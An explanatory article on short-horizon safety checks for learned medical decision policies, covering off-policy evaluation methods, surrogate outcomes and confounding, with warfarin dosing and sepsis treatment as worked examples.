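# Short-horizon safety checks for new decision policies in high-stakes settings

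## What a short-horizon safety check is and why decision-makers want one

A short-horizon safety check estimates a new rule's long-term results from past records and the rule's first days or weeks of operation. Decision-makers want one because they must choose whether to keep the rule months or years before they have the results that would settle the choice.

Suppose a clinic prescribes the blood thinner warfarin to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that makes a stroke about five times as likely. Too little warfarin leaves these patients at risk of clots, too much puts them at risk of bleeding, and foods and other drugs change the effect of a dose. Staff therefore test each patient's blood every few weeks and adjust the dose to keep a number called the INR (international normalized ratio) between 2 and 3. They have so far followed a written rule, but the clinic now wants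 to switch to one that a computer program has learned from past cases. The outcome that matters is whether a patient has a stroke or a major bleed within two years, but the clinic has to decide after ten weeks whether to continue with the new rule.

This example resembles a real study. In *Optimizing warfarin dosing for patients with atrial fibrillation using machine learning*, Petch, Nelson and colleagues (2024) compared a written rule with a learned one on the records of 28,232 warfarin patients from four large drug trials. The written rule raises the dose by 15% when the INR is below 1.5 and by 10% when it is between 1.5 and 2, makes no change inside the target range, and cuts the dose in similar steps above it. The learned rule makes larger changes. When the INR was below 1.5, it recommended a change of more than 20% in 63% of cases.

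Both rules are decision policies, which a user applies repeatedly to choose an action based on what they know about each case. That knowledge is called the state, and here it consists of the recent INR readings and the current dose. The action is the change of dose. The clinic's records were produced under the existing policy, the written rule, which researchers usually call the "behaviour policy". The learned rule is the new policy whose safety is in question, usually called the "target policy".

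The reward is a number that scores what happens. Petch and colleagues gave one point for each day with the INR in range. The clinic gives one point if a patient goes two years without a stroke or major bleed, and zero otherwise. The full horizon is the two years over which the clinic judges the outcome, and the short horizon is the ten weeks it has seen when it makes the check. The policy value is the average total reward over the full horizon: V(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ], where π is the policy, each r is the reward at one step, n is the number of steps in the full horizon and E is the average over patients and over chance. For the clinic, this is the share of patients who reach two years without a stroke or major bleed.

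How much the clinic can rely on its records depends first on coverage, meaning whether the records contain enough cases like those the new policy will produce. If every doctor had strictly followed the written rule, which never changes the dose by more than 15%, the records would contain no cases of a 25% increase. The doctors in the trials varied more. When the INR was below 1.5, they left the dose unchanged 32% of the time and raised it by more than 20% another 36% of the time, so the data do contain large increases. A drug that the clinic had never prescribed would be a novel action, which is an action the new policy can take but that does not appear in the records.

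The other worry is confounding, which is bias that arises when the reasons for past decisions also affected the outcomes. Some doctors in the trials raised the dose steeply although the INR was already above 3.5. When Petch and colleagues reviewed these cases, they found patients who were restarting warfarin after a pause, for instance for emergency surgery. If such patients later bled more often because of the surgery, a careless comparison would attribute the bleeding to the dose. Differences between hospitals can also cause confounding. Centres whose dosing agreed more closely with the learned rule had fewer strokes, clots and bleeds, but they may have been better centres in general. So the researchers looked at patients at the same centres who took a different drug, dabigatran. They found no clear link between these patients' outcomes and how closely their centre's warfarin dosing agreed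 with the rule, which is evidence against that explanation but doesn't rule it out.

### The delay

The trials behind the Petch study recorded roughly one ischaemic stroke (a stroke caused by a blocked vessel) and a little over three major bleeds per 100 warfarin patients a year, or about four events in total. If a clinic starts 500 patients on the new policy, and the policy is exactly as good as the old one, the clinic should expect about four events in ten weeks and forty in two years. If the new policy makes events 50% more common, it should expect six and sixty. Chance alone will often move a count of four up or down by two, so at ten weeks the clinic cannot tell from the count whether the policy is harmful. At two years it probably can, but by then a harmful policy would have led to about twenty extra strokes and bleeds.

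Other fields wait longer for results. *Short-Long Policy Evaluation with Novel Actions* (Nam, Chandak and Brunskill, 2024) gives the examples of treatments that doctors assess by five-year survival and teaching software that schools judge by an annual national exam. Online companies have a milder version of the problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 26 experts from online platforms and universities said that a typical experiment lasts between three days and three months, while the platforms guide their decisions by quarterly or annual results. None of these organisations can postpone the decision until the evidence is complete, because leaving a new policy running is also a decision.

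The obvious solution is to measure something that changes sooner. For warfarin that is the INR, and researchers already judge new dosing systems by it. In *AI-WAR*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed 400 patients for at least three months, half of whom used a warfarin-management program. Their main measure was the share of time that a patient's INR was in range. After matching similar patients across the two groups, they found a median of 81.3% with the program and 48.7% without. They also counted fewer adverse events among the program's users. But the patients had chosen their own group, and three months of well-controlled INR does not show that a patient will go two years without a stroke. An early measurement used in place of a later outcome is called a surrogate, and a short-horizon check needs a defensible way to infer the later outcome from it.

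### The check in five steps

For the clinic, a full check after ten weeks would go like this.

1. The clinic assembles its historical records. It needs, for each of say 5,000 past patients, the INR readings and doses of the first ten weeks and also what had happened by the end of two years.
2. It runs the new policy on a limited number of patients, here 500, for ten weeks, and records the same early measurements.
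3. An analyst works out from the old records how the first ten weeks relate to the two-year outcome, applies that relation to each of the 500 new patients, and averages the predictions. The average is the estimated policy value.
4. The clinic compares the estimate, with its margin of error, against a threshold. At four events per 100 patients a year, about 92% of patients on the existing policy reach two years unharmed, and the clinic might have settled beforehand on 90% as the least it will accept.
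5. It continues, holds or stops. An estimate of 93% with a narrow margin lets the policy go on. An estimate of 85% ends it. If the estimate is 91% but the truth could plausibly lie anywhere from 86% to 96%, the clinic holds: it enrols nobody new and collects more data.

The gate is the rule that turns the estimate into one of these three decisions. The clinic has to set it before seeing the estimate, because people who have already seen a disappointing number easily find reasons to lower the threshold. The gate can produce a false pass, which lets a harmful policy continue, or a false stop, which halts a sound one. These two errors are rarely equally harmful.

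### Before exposure and after it

A clinic can also leave out the second step and make a check before any patient has followed the new policy. It can use its historical records to work out what the policy would have recommended at every past visit. It can go a little further with silent deployment, in which the program runs on current patients and stores its recommendations while the doctors go on dosing as before. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) places this stage between tests on past data and limited use in care. Silent deployment can reveal that the program has trouble processing the clinic's real data, or that it disagrees with the doctors at half of visits.

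At this stage, the clinic has not observed any outcomes caused by the new policy. It estimates the policy's performance from records alone, so the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the records cover the policy's actions and how much confounding they contain. If an action is new, there are no past cases to estimate from. The advantage of testing at this stage is that a bad policy hasn't hurt anyone.

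After ten weeks of use, the clinic has INR readings from patients whose doses the new policy set, has seen whether doctors follow its advice, and has recorded a handful of strokes and bleeds. By then, 500 people have borne whatever risk there was. The remaining 94 weeks are missing, so the analyst fills them in from patients who spent those weeks under the existing policy. This step relies on the assumption, called soft surrogacy, that the new and existing policies lead to the same average later outcome given the same early course. The assumption is stronger than it may seem, because the new policy keeps choosing doses for the rest of the two years, and any harm that builds up through those later choices is invisible in the early data unless the early data happen to predict it.

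The two checks serve different purposes, and it makes sense to check policies against the records first, to rule out the plainly bad ones, and then try only the remaining policies on patients.

### Where the idea comes from

The check on records comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a policy from rewards. Researchers in that field often want to know the value of a policy without trying it out, so they estimate it from records made under another policy, which they call off-policy evaluation. In *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, Guo, Thomas and Brunskill (2017) explain that trying a policy in the real world "can be risky and costly". They also note that the amount of data a standard method needs can grow exponentially with the number of decisions in a row, which is the drawback that matters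 most for a two-year horizon.

The idea of using an early measurement in place of a later outcome comes from medicine. *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, a guide from the US drug regulator, the FDA, describes surrogate endpoints as substitutes for outcomes which, "like strokes, might take a very long time to study". Its main example is blood pressure. Many trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering blood pressure prevents strokes, so a new trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes. Between 2010 and 2012, the agency approved 45% of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate endpoint. The clinic has weaker evidence for its check, because the relation between results at ten weeks and at two years comes from one set of records and one earlier policy.

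The practice of deciding partway also comes from clinical trials. In an interim analysis, statisticians examine the data while a trial is still running and may end it early if the treatment has already been shown to work or is very unlikely to be. *ICH E20*, an international guideline introduced on EMA's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials*, covers trials that change course after an interim analysis and requires investigators to specify the possible changes beforehand. In practice, *Considerations for the planning, conduct and reporting of clinical trials* (2024) complains, plans for interim analyses are sometimes poorly set out, which leaves the results open to misreading. An interim analysis usually has one advantage over the clinic's check, because it measures the outcome of interest itself in patients who have been in the trial long enough.

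Nam, Chandak and Brunskill combined these elements in July 2024. They studied how to evaluate a new policy with novel actions, using a short run of that policy and full-length records of older ones. Their main aim was to predict the new policy's long-run value, but they also suggested using the prediction as a safety check. An organisation could mark as unsafe any new policy whose predicted value fell below a threshold drawn from past data, and continue only those that "pass some initial safety check". They tested this on a simulator of HIV treatment with a full horizon of 200 five-day steps, or about two and three-quarter years. The threshold was a score of 100, which cut off the worst 10% of the historical data, and by that standard 5 of 50 policies were truly unsafe. They found that their method sorted safe from unsafe policies more accurately, and after a shorter run, than the alternatives.

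The result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. With 45 safe policies out of 50, a check that passed everything would be right 90% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how many of the five dangerous ones got through. One rival method used no data from the short run and estimated the values poorly, yet it still flagged dangerous policies reasonably well, which surprised the researchers. They ask anyone working in a high-stakes setting to consider their method's assumptions carefully before deploying it.

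### What a check buys, and what it can cost

If the clinic's new policy raises strokes and bleeds by half, and the extra harm is spread evenly over the two years, stopping at ten weeks spares the 500 patients about 18 of the 20 additional events. If the new policy is better than the old one, passing the check early lets other patients benefit from it perhaps a year and a half sooner.

There is some evidence that such a short observation period can be enough. *Predicting Long Term Sequential Policy Value Using Softer Surrogates* (Nam, Nie and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same Stanford group, simulated 20 steps of treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure. It used 5,000 historical patients and 500 on a new policy that could add a further drug. After two steps, a tenth of the horizon and about the same fraction as the clinic's ten weeks, the method's predictions already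 distinguished the new policy from the old with p-values below one in a million. However, the patients were simulated and the new policy was in fact better, so the test showed that the method can recognise an improvement quickly, but not whether it can catch a harm.

Outside simulators, online platforms have the most experience with short-horizon checks. The experts whom Sigerson and colleagues brought together mostly thought that effects rarely change sign between the short and the long run. Their paper cites 200 experiments at Netflix in which the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. That is a good record for a streaming service, but it means that about ten of the two-week decisions would have been wrong, even judged by results at only two months. A clinic would want to know what those ten experiments had in common.

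Some harms appear too late for any early check to find. Nam, Nie and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which two policies lead through the same states until the last step, where one earns 100 points and the other earns nothing. Before that step, no method can tell the policies apart, however many patients the analyst has data on. Real cases are seldom this extreme, but an aggressive treatment that shrinks a cancer at first and harms the patient later comes close.

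A false pass is worse than ignorance because it looks like evidence. Before the check, everyone at the clinic knows that the two-year result is unknown, and they watch patients accordingly. Afterwards, they have a report with a figure of 93%, and they treat it as a reason to enrol more patients and review them less often. Zhao similarly complains that in healthcare research, a good score on historical data is too easily taken as evidence of better care.

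According to FDA's *Accelerated Approval* page, the agency may approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumours, long before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then test whether they do, and the agency can withdraw the approval if they don't. A clinic that treated its ten-week pass the same way would keep counting strokes and bleeds for the full two years and keep the old rule ready to use.

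## Judging a new policy from historical records before anyone is exposed to it

Before any patient follows the learned rule, the clinic can estimate the rule's value only from records of what happened under the doses that doctors chose. An analyst can focus on past patients whose treatment happened to match the rule, or model how patients respond to each dose and predict the outcomes that the records don't show. Most off-policy evaluation methods use one of these approaches or combine them.

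### Reweighting past patients

Importance sampling keeps the real outcomes and changes how much each one counts. A past patient counts for more if the new policy would have been likely to treat them as the doctors did, and for less if not. The estimated policy value is

V̂ = (w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

where N is the number of records, Rᵢ is the total reward in record i and wᵢ is that record's weight. To find the weight, the analyst goes through the decisions in the record one by one. At each, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that the existing policy would. The weight is the product of all these ratios. If the new policy would have raised a dose with probability 0.8 and the doctors with probability 0.4, that decision contributes a factor of 2.

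The estimate is unbiased, meaning it would average out to the true value over many sets of records, only if the analyst has the doctors' probabilities right and the doctors sometimes took each action that the new policy might take. Doctors don't write down probabilities, so the analyst usually has to estimate them from the same records.

Even when both conditions hold, an estimate from a single set of records can be far off. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 records with ten dosing decisions in each, and at every decision the doctors chose the new policy's dose half the time. The new policy always recommends the same dose for the same state, so a single disagreement gives a record a weight of zero. The chance that a record agrees at all ten decisions is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about 10 of the 10,000 records match the new policy, and each has a weight of 1,024. If nine of these ten patients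 avoided a stroke or major bleed, the estimated policy value is 9 × 1,024 / 10,000, or 92%. If eight did, it is 82%, and the clinic would reject the policy because of one more unlucky patient. If all ten did, it is 102%, which is impossible.

The clinic's real horizon is 26 decisions, with a visit every four weeks for two years. At the same rate of agreement, the clinic would need about 67 million records to expect one match. Guo, Thomas and Brunskill warned about this exponential growth.

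Analysts often divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N, a method called weighted importance sampling. This introduces some bias but makes the estimate vary much less, and it rules out impossible values such as 102%. In the example, the estimate is the share of the ten matching patients who stayed well, which is nine out of ten, or 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to nearly 100%.

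When records are weighted unequally, a figure such as "based on 10,000 records" is misleading. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted records that would carry about as much information as the weighted ones. The usual formula, from Leslie Kish, is (Σw)² / Σw², the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Ten records with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one of the ten has a weight of 1,000 and the others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is barely above 1, because that one record almost entirely determines the estimate.

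Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, showed how small the effective sample size can be in practice. They used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, setting aside 3,855 for testing, and trained a policy that chose doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, every four hours. They counted the test patients whose records had a weight above zero, a simpler measure than Kish's, and found only 25 on average. The count was only 167 even for the policy closest to the doctors' own, which in every state gives the treatment that doctors most often gave.

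### Which patients remain

The 25 remaining patients also had unusually short stays in intensive care, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals compared with 13 for all patients. Patients with short stays are more likely to remain in the sample because their records contain fewer decisions that could differ from the policy's.

This selection can make a dangerous policy look good. When Gottesman and colleagues used a form of weighted importance sampling to evaluate a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors, it appeared to outperform every other policy, including the doctors'. Only untreated patients matched this policy, and doctors had left them untreated because they were less ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), also about sepsis, describes the same problem for a policy that withholds treatment only from critical patients.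 Doctors almost never do this, so the records of critical patients get weights close to zero, and most of the deaths have almost no effect on the estimate.

Doroudi, Thomas and Brunskill show in *Importance Sampling for Fair Policy Selection* that importance sampling can choose the worse of two policies more often than not. In their simplest example there is one decision, and action A earns 0.1 points while action B earns 1. The existing policy chooses A 90% of the time, and the new policy always chooses B. If the analyst has only one record, there is a 90% chance that it shows action A. The estimate is then 0 for the new policy and 0.1 for the existing one, so the analyst keeps the existing policy. In the other 10% of cases, the estimate for the new policy is 10, which is ten times its true value. These errors cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even though the analyst makes the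 wrong choice 90% of the time. More records help, but for any fixed number of them, the analyst will still usually choose the worse policy if the existing policy takes the better action rarely enough.

The other case they describe is closer to the clinic's. Half of all episodes last 2 steps and half last 80. One policy does well in the short episodes and earns about 1 point on average, while another does well in the long ones and earns about 40. With 1,000 records from a policy that chose at random, the typical estimates were 0.98 for the first policy and 0.01 for the second. The weight of a long record is a product of many ratios, most of them below one, so the long episodes contributed little to the estimates. Warfarin records also vary in length, since patients move away, stop the drug or die. If a policy's benefits come late in treatment, importance sampling is likely to undervalue it.

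Doroudi and colleagues also give a condition under which a comparison is fair, meaning that the better policy is at least as likely to win as the worse one. The condition is that the largest possible weights are small compared with the product of the square root of the number of records and the smallest difference in value that the analyst cares about. In the ten-decision example, with a difference of five percentage points, the clinic would need about 146 million records. They concede that the condition is very cautious and would often lead to the answer that no fair comparison is possible.

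### Requiring a lower bound

Since one estimate can be so far off, it is safer to ask how low the true value could plausibly be. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, derived a lower bound that suits importance sampling. The analyst multiplies each record's reward by its weight and cuts off any result above a ceiling c. If n is the number of records, Ȳ the average of the results and s² their variance, then the true policy value is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than

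L = Ȳ − 7c·ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2s²·ln(2/δ) / n)

The first deduction allows for how large a single result could be, and the second for how widely the results vary. Capping large results at c is safe because rewards here are never negative, so it can only lower the average. The analyst has to choose c without looking at the records used to compute the bound, so Thomas and colleagues set aside a twentieth of the data for choosing it.

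The ceiling makes a large difference. In a test on 100,000 records from a standard toy problem, in which a program learns to drive an underpowered car up a hill and the score lies between 0 and 1, the average weighted result was 0.191 and the bound that uses the ceiling was 0.154. A textbook bound, the Chernoff–Hoeffding inequality, gave about minus 5.8 million because it depends on the largest result that could in theory occur. That was about 2.5 billion, although the largest result that did occur was 316.

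The bound becomes a safety check once someone sets a minimum for it to exceed. In a companion paper, *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and their program returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most δ. In *Lecture 14* of a reinforcement learning course, Brunskill (2020) uses the existing policy's value as the minimum, so a new policy passes only if its lower bound exceeds that value.

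For the clinic, that value is about 92%. With nine good outcomes among ten matching records and δ at 0.05, the bound is below zero for every choice of c, so the policy rightly fails, because ten patients are too little evidence. Passing is hard even with ideal data. If 900 past patients had followed the new policy exactly, all with a weight of 1, and 95% of them had stayed well, the bound would be just over 92%. The clinic would therefore reject many good policies for lack of evidence. These false stops would keep patients from a better treatment without exposing anyone to a worse one.

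The error rate applies only to a single test of one policy. A clinic that tests twenty candidate policies on the same records and keeps whichever passes has a higher chance of being wrong than that rate.

### Predicting one decision at a time

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need whole records in which every action matches the new policy's choice. It estimates a function Q(s, a), the average reward still to come if a patient in state s receives action a now and the new policy makes every later decision.

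1. Split the records into single decisions. Each has a state, an action, the reward that followed and the next state.
2. Start with a Q that is zero everywhere.
3. For each decision, calculate a target. This is the reward that followed plus the current Q for the next state, assuming that the new policy chooses the action there. If the record ends, the target is just the reward.
4. Fit a statistical model that predicts the targets from the state and the action. This model is the new Q.
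5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, at least once for every decision in the longest record.
6. Take each patient's starting state, look up Q for the action that the new policy would choose there, and average the results. The average is the estimated policy value.

The clinic's only reward comes at the end of the two years, so after the first pass Q is informative only for the last visit. The second pass uses those values to compute targets for the second-to-last visit, and each later pass extends this one visit further back until it reaches the first.

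Matching individual decisions instead of whole patient records yields far more usable data. Only ten of the 10,000 records match the new policy throughout, but 50,000 of the 100,000 decisions in the full set of records match it. One patient's record can provide evidence about a large dose increase in March and another's about what follows in April, even though neither patient followed the new policy throughout.

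This only works if the recorded state contains everything relevant about the patient's past. If a patient's third large increase in a row is more dangerous than the first, and the state includes only the latest INR and dose, Q averages the two situations. Gottesman and colleagues tested how much the choice of state matters by sorting patients into 100 groups and treating the group as the state. When they repeated the sorting from a different random start, the learned policies recommended the same treatment only 26% of the time. Errors can also build up, because each pass fits its model to targets that contain the previous pass's errors.

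Model-based estimates tend to vary less than importance sampling estimates, but they can look precise and still be wrong. Gottesman and colleagues used the sepsis data to build a model of how patients respond to treatment, then used the model to estimate the value of their learned policy. They calculated that the estimate, taken at face value, implied that no patients would die and that they would leave intensive care in less than half the usual time, whereas 21% of the patients in the data had died.

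Many programs that learn a policy calculate Q values along the way, and reading the policy's value directly from them makes this problem worse. Such a program picks the action with the highest Q, and an action often has the highest Q because the program has overestimated it. Fitted Q-evaluation takes the policy as given, so it doesn't select overestimated actions in this way. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, compared the two on stroke patients' records. Over about 450 training runs, the direct Q-value estimates were 5 to 131 times larger than those from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites earlier work by Tang and Wiens on ranking policies, where rankings from fitted Q-evaluation had a correlation of 0.89 with the true order, compared with less than 0.3 for rankings from direct Q-values.

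### Correcting a model with real outcomes

Doubly robust estimation starts from a model's prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. For a single decision, the estimate is the average over all records of

Q̂(s, a_new) + w × (R − Q̂(s, a))

where Q̂ is the model, a_new is the action that the new policy would choose, a is the action that the doctor took and w is the weight as before. Suppose the model predicts that 95% of patients will stay well under the new policy. If it also predicted 95% for the past patients who did receive the new policy's action, and only 90% of them stayed well, the correction lowers the estimate to 90%. The method gets its name because the estimate is approximately right if either the model or the weights are right.

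If few records match the new policy's decisions, there is little data for correcting the model's errors. Gottesman and colleagues' doubly robust estimates suggested that the learned sepsis policy was better than the doctors'. When they used weighted importance sampling without a model, the estimates varied more and the advantage disappeared. They concluded that the model's overestimate of the policy's value had biased the doubly robust result.

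*PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to synthetic patients. The method splits the records in half and uses one half to train a generative model, a program that can produce artificial patient histories. The model generates histories in which the new policy makes the decisions, and their average result is the initial estimate. For each real patient in the other half, the model generates synthetic patients with the same starting state, and the method subtracts their average result from the real patient's reweighted outcome. Adding the average difference to the estimate corrects for the bias of the synthetic data. The method then swaps the two halves, repeats the procedure and averages the two estimates. The confidence interval allows for the variation in both the synthetic results and the correction.

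They also offer a method for patients who all start in the same condition, which suits a doctor choosing a policy for people at one stage of a disease. It uses conformal prediction, which builds an interval from the errors a model made on past cases. They report that their intervals reliably contained the true value, while those of earlier methods for using synthetic data did not, in tests on simulators of stock control, robotics and healthcare and on one set of real hospital records.

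The clinic could easily generate a million synthetic patients, but this would hardly narrow the interval if only ten real patients were available for the correction. The guarantee for the whole-population method also holds only in the limit of infinite data. Mandyam and colleagues cap the largest weights to keep intervals from becoming enormous. The cap grows with the square root of the number of records, and their theory leaves out the bias it introduces. For 10,000 records the cap would be on the order of 100, whereas the ten matching patients in the clinic's example each have a weight of 1,024, so the cap would discard about nine-tenths of the correction.

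### Actions that nobody has taken

All of these methods fail when the new policy includes an action that never appears in the records. Suppose a fifth of the clinic's patients have poor kidney function, and the new policy gives them a drug the clinic has never prescribed but treats everyone else as before. Importance sampling gives the patients with poor kidney function a weight of zero, since none of them received the drug. The other 80% stay well 92% of the time. The estimated policy value is therefore 0.8 × 92%, or about 74%, which makes the policy look bad even if the drug is excellent.

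Weighted importance sampling divides by the remaining weights and gives 92%, and it would do so whether the drug cured or killed everyone. Fitted Q-evaluation must estimate Q for a drug that is absent from its data, so its estimate depends on the form of the statistical model and not on the drug's effects. A doubly robust estimate can't correct this because there are no outcomes from patients who took the drug. The guarantees of Mandyam and colleagues assume that both policies can take the same actions.

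The lower bound of Thomas and colleagues remains valid when the records lack an action, because that action's rewards count as zero, which can only lower the bound. So a policy with a novel action is no more likely than any other to pass wrongly, but the clinic will almost never be able to show that it should pass.

Actions that doctors very rarely took cause nearly the same problem, and programs tend to recommend them. The sepsis program that Gottesman and colleagues trained often recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients. These patients nearly always received aggressive treatment and often died anyway, so the records contained many deaths after aggressive treatment and almost none after minimal treatment. The researchers advise considering only actions that doctors have taken often enough to evaluate, because "we cannot evaluate things that we have not tried." To learn about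 the new drug, the clinic will have to give it to some patients, and there are methods for learning as much as possible from a short live run.

### Why no estimator removes confounding

Even with a million records that cover every action, the estimate can be wrong if doctors acted on something they didn't record.

Suppose half of the patients whose INR is too low are frail, but their frailty isn't recorded. Over two years, 84% of the frail patients and 96% of the others stay well, regardless of the size of the dose change. Doctors worry about bleeding in frail patients, so they give a large dose increase to only 20% of them, compared with 80% of the others. As a result, four-fifths of the patients who receive a large increase are not frail. Of all the patients who receive one, 93.6% stay well, compared with 86.4% of those who don't.

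A new policy that gives everyone a large increase would have a true value of 90%, the same as the existing policy. Importance sampling, fitted Q-evaluation and any doubly robust mixture of the two would all estimate it at 93.6%, because each compares patients who look alike in the records. More records would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting the error, so with a million records the lower bound would also be close to 93.6% and the policy would pass.

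Gottesman and colleagues stress that no statistical test can show that the records include every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome. Someone who knows the disease has to judge what doctors take into account and whether the records contain it. An analyst can also calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain the result. Doctors can then at least judge whether a factor that strong is likely to exist.

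Simpler comparisons are no more reliable. Some researchers plot the death rate against the gap between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended, and take it as a good sign if deaths are lowest where the gap is zero. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their learned policy, but they found a similar one for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, which was enough to produce the pattern. Petch and colleagues faced a similar problem when they compared warfarin centres.

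### An apparent gain in a stroke registry

Rhee's study is a detailed example of an evaluation that seemed to succeed and then failed. The data come from a registry of stroke patients at 20 large South Korean hospitals, and the main analysis covers 44,894 patients admitted since April 2018. A program learned which of six drug strategies for preventing clots to choose, once in the acute phase and once at discharge. The outcome was a disability score three months later, from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Importance sampling was of no use because the effective sample size, by Kish's formula, was about 94 patients. Rhee therefore used fitted Q-evaluation to estimate how much better the learned policy was than the doctors'.

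With a standard reward based on the disability score, the estimated gain was +0.0069 (p = 0.048). When Rhee added a penalty for patients whose condition worsened sharply within 72 hours, the estimated gain rose to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). One full point of disability is worth 0.167 on this scale, so the larger gain is about six hundredths of a point. That would have made little difference to patients, but someone could easily have cited the p-value of 0.0002 to claim that the program beats doctors.

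Rhee then removed baseline severity from the reward. A separate model predicted each patient's disability from their condition on admission, without information about treatment, and accounted for 70% of the variation. The new reward measured how much better or worse the patient had done than predicted. After the same adjustment to the penalty for early worsening, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, in 35,744 patients, the gain fell from +0.0133 to −0.0004.

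According to Rhee, the unadjusted score mostly reflects how ill patients were on arrival. Sicker patients receive more intensive treatment and also end up more disabled, so the evaluation can wrongly attribute the effect of severity to treatment. For example, a policy that favours the drugs doctors usually give in mild cases might score well because those patients tend to recover well anyway. Rhee calls this reward-embedded confounding.

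The explanation is plausible but incomplete. Subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's condition at admission lowers the value of both policies by the same amount, so in a perfect evaluation the difference between them would stay the same. The difference changed, which suggests that fitted Q-evaluation had not properly separated severity from treatment, even though severity was in the data. Some of the fall may also have other causes, because the adjusted reward left out a penalty for death and a bonus for patients with little or no disability, and Rhee seems to have trained a new policy for each reward.

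The E-value, a common safeguard, did not reveal the problem. It measures how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. For the +0.0101 gain it was 18.37, which would normally be very reassuring, but severity was a measured factor, so the E-value did not address it. Rhee also had to improvise a way to convert the difference in policy values into the risk ratio that the E-value requires, and under other assumptions the same result gives E-values as high as 302.

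Two analyses that did not use reinforcement learning support the conclusion. In a simpler comparison of patients who did and didn't receive statins, the benefit shrank by 75% after adjustment for severity. A direct analysis of repeat strokes found no significant reduction for any of the treatments compared.

The study, however, uses only one registry and is a preprint by a single author, who works for JLK, a medical AI company. The p-values come from a test that treats 15 overlapping analyses of the same patients as independent, so the 0.0002 is probably weaker evidence than it looks. The hospitals already followed treatment guidelines closely, so a program had little room to do better. And 98.3% of the recorded patient features did not change between the two decisions, so the study provides little evidence about policies that, like the clinic's, respond to new measurements over many months.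 It does show that a small gain with an impressive p-value can depend on how the analyst defines the reward. Rhee turns the lessons into a six-step checklist for other studies.

### The AI Clinician

Komorowski and colleagues made the best-known claim of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They presented the AI Clinician, a program that had learned from intensive-care records how to treat sepsis, and used weighted importance sampling to estimate that its policy would save more lives than doctors' decisions.

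Three of the AI Clinician paper's five authors had also co-written the paper by Gottesman and colleagues, which came out a few months earlier and called importance sampling unreliable for managing sepsis. In 2021, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* proposed another sepsis policy and omitted off-policy evaluation on the grounds that an obviously bad policy could score very well. Rhee points out that the AI Clinician's evaluation relied on weighted importance sampling alone, without fitted Q-evaluation or any check on whether severity had influenced the reward. It is a little unfair to hold a 2018 paper to a standard from 2026. The criticism is that the evaluation could not have distinguished good advice from bad, which does not show that the AI Clinician's advice was bad.

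Gottesman and colleagues still recommended using historical records for smaller tasks, such as finding which of doctors' existing practices work best or proposing small changes to an existing policy. Small changes are easier to evaluate because more records match the new policy. If the clinic restricted its new policy so that doctors had chosen the same dose 90% of the time instead of half the time, about 3,500 of the 10,000 ten-decision records would match it throughout, rather than ten.

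## Predicting the full outcome from a short run of the new policy

Ten weeks of data from the new policy are not enough by themselves to predict the outcome of the remaining 94 weeks. In an extreme example from Nam, Nie and colleagues, two policies differ only at the last step, and one earns 100 points while the other earns none. Both policies produce the same data before that step, so any formula applied to the data gives the same estimate for both, even if the run stops just one step short of the end. An estimate of 50 is wrong by 50 points for each policy, and any other estimate is wrong by more than 50 for one of them.

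Every method therefore needs an assumption about what happens after the short run. The crudest is that rewards continue as they began, so the analyst can multiply the average reward so far, or the latest one, by the number of steps in the full horizon. The clinic can't do this because it awards its single point only at two years. A more demanding assumption is that the short run already includes every state that patients will ever reach. The analyst can then use the run alone to learn how patients move between states and simulate the remaining weeks, but a ten-week run seldom covers every state. The methods described here use old records to supply the missing information, and each needs its own assumption about how far those records apply to the new policy.

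### Learning from patients who began the same way

Nam, Chandak and Brunskill named their main method SLEV, for short-long estimation of value. It applies when the reward depends only on the states a patient passes through, so the analyst can leave out the actions. A drug's absence from the records doesn't by itself prevent the analyst from using the method, as long as the patients who take the drug go through states that past patients also went through.

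Let x be a patient's states over the short horizon, and let G be the total reward over the full horizon. The old records contain both x and G, but the short run of the new policy provides only x.

1. Estimate the density ratio w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x), which measures how much more common an early course is under the new policy than in the old records.
2. Find the function f that best predicts G from x in the old records, by minimising Σ w(xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − Gᵢ)².
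3. Apply f to the early course of each of the m patients on the new policy and take the average, V̂ = (1/m) Σ f(xⱼ).

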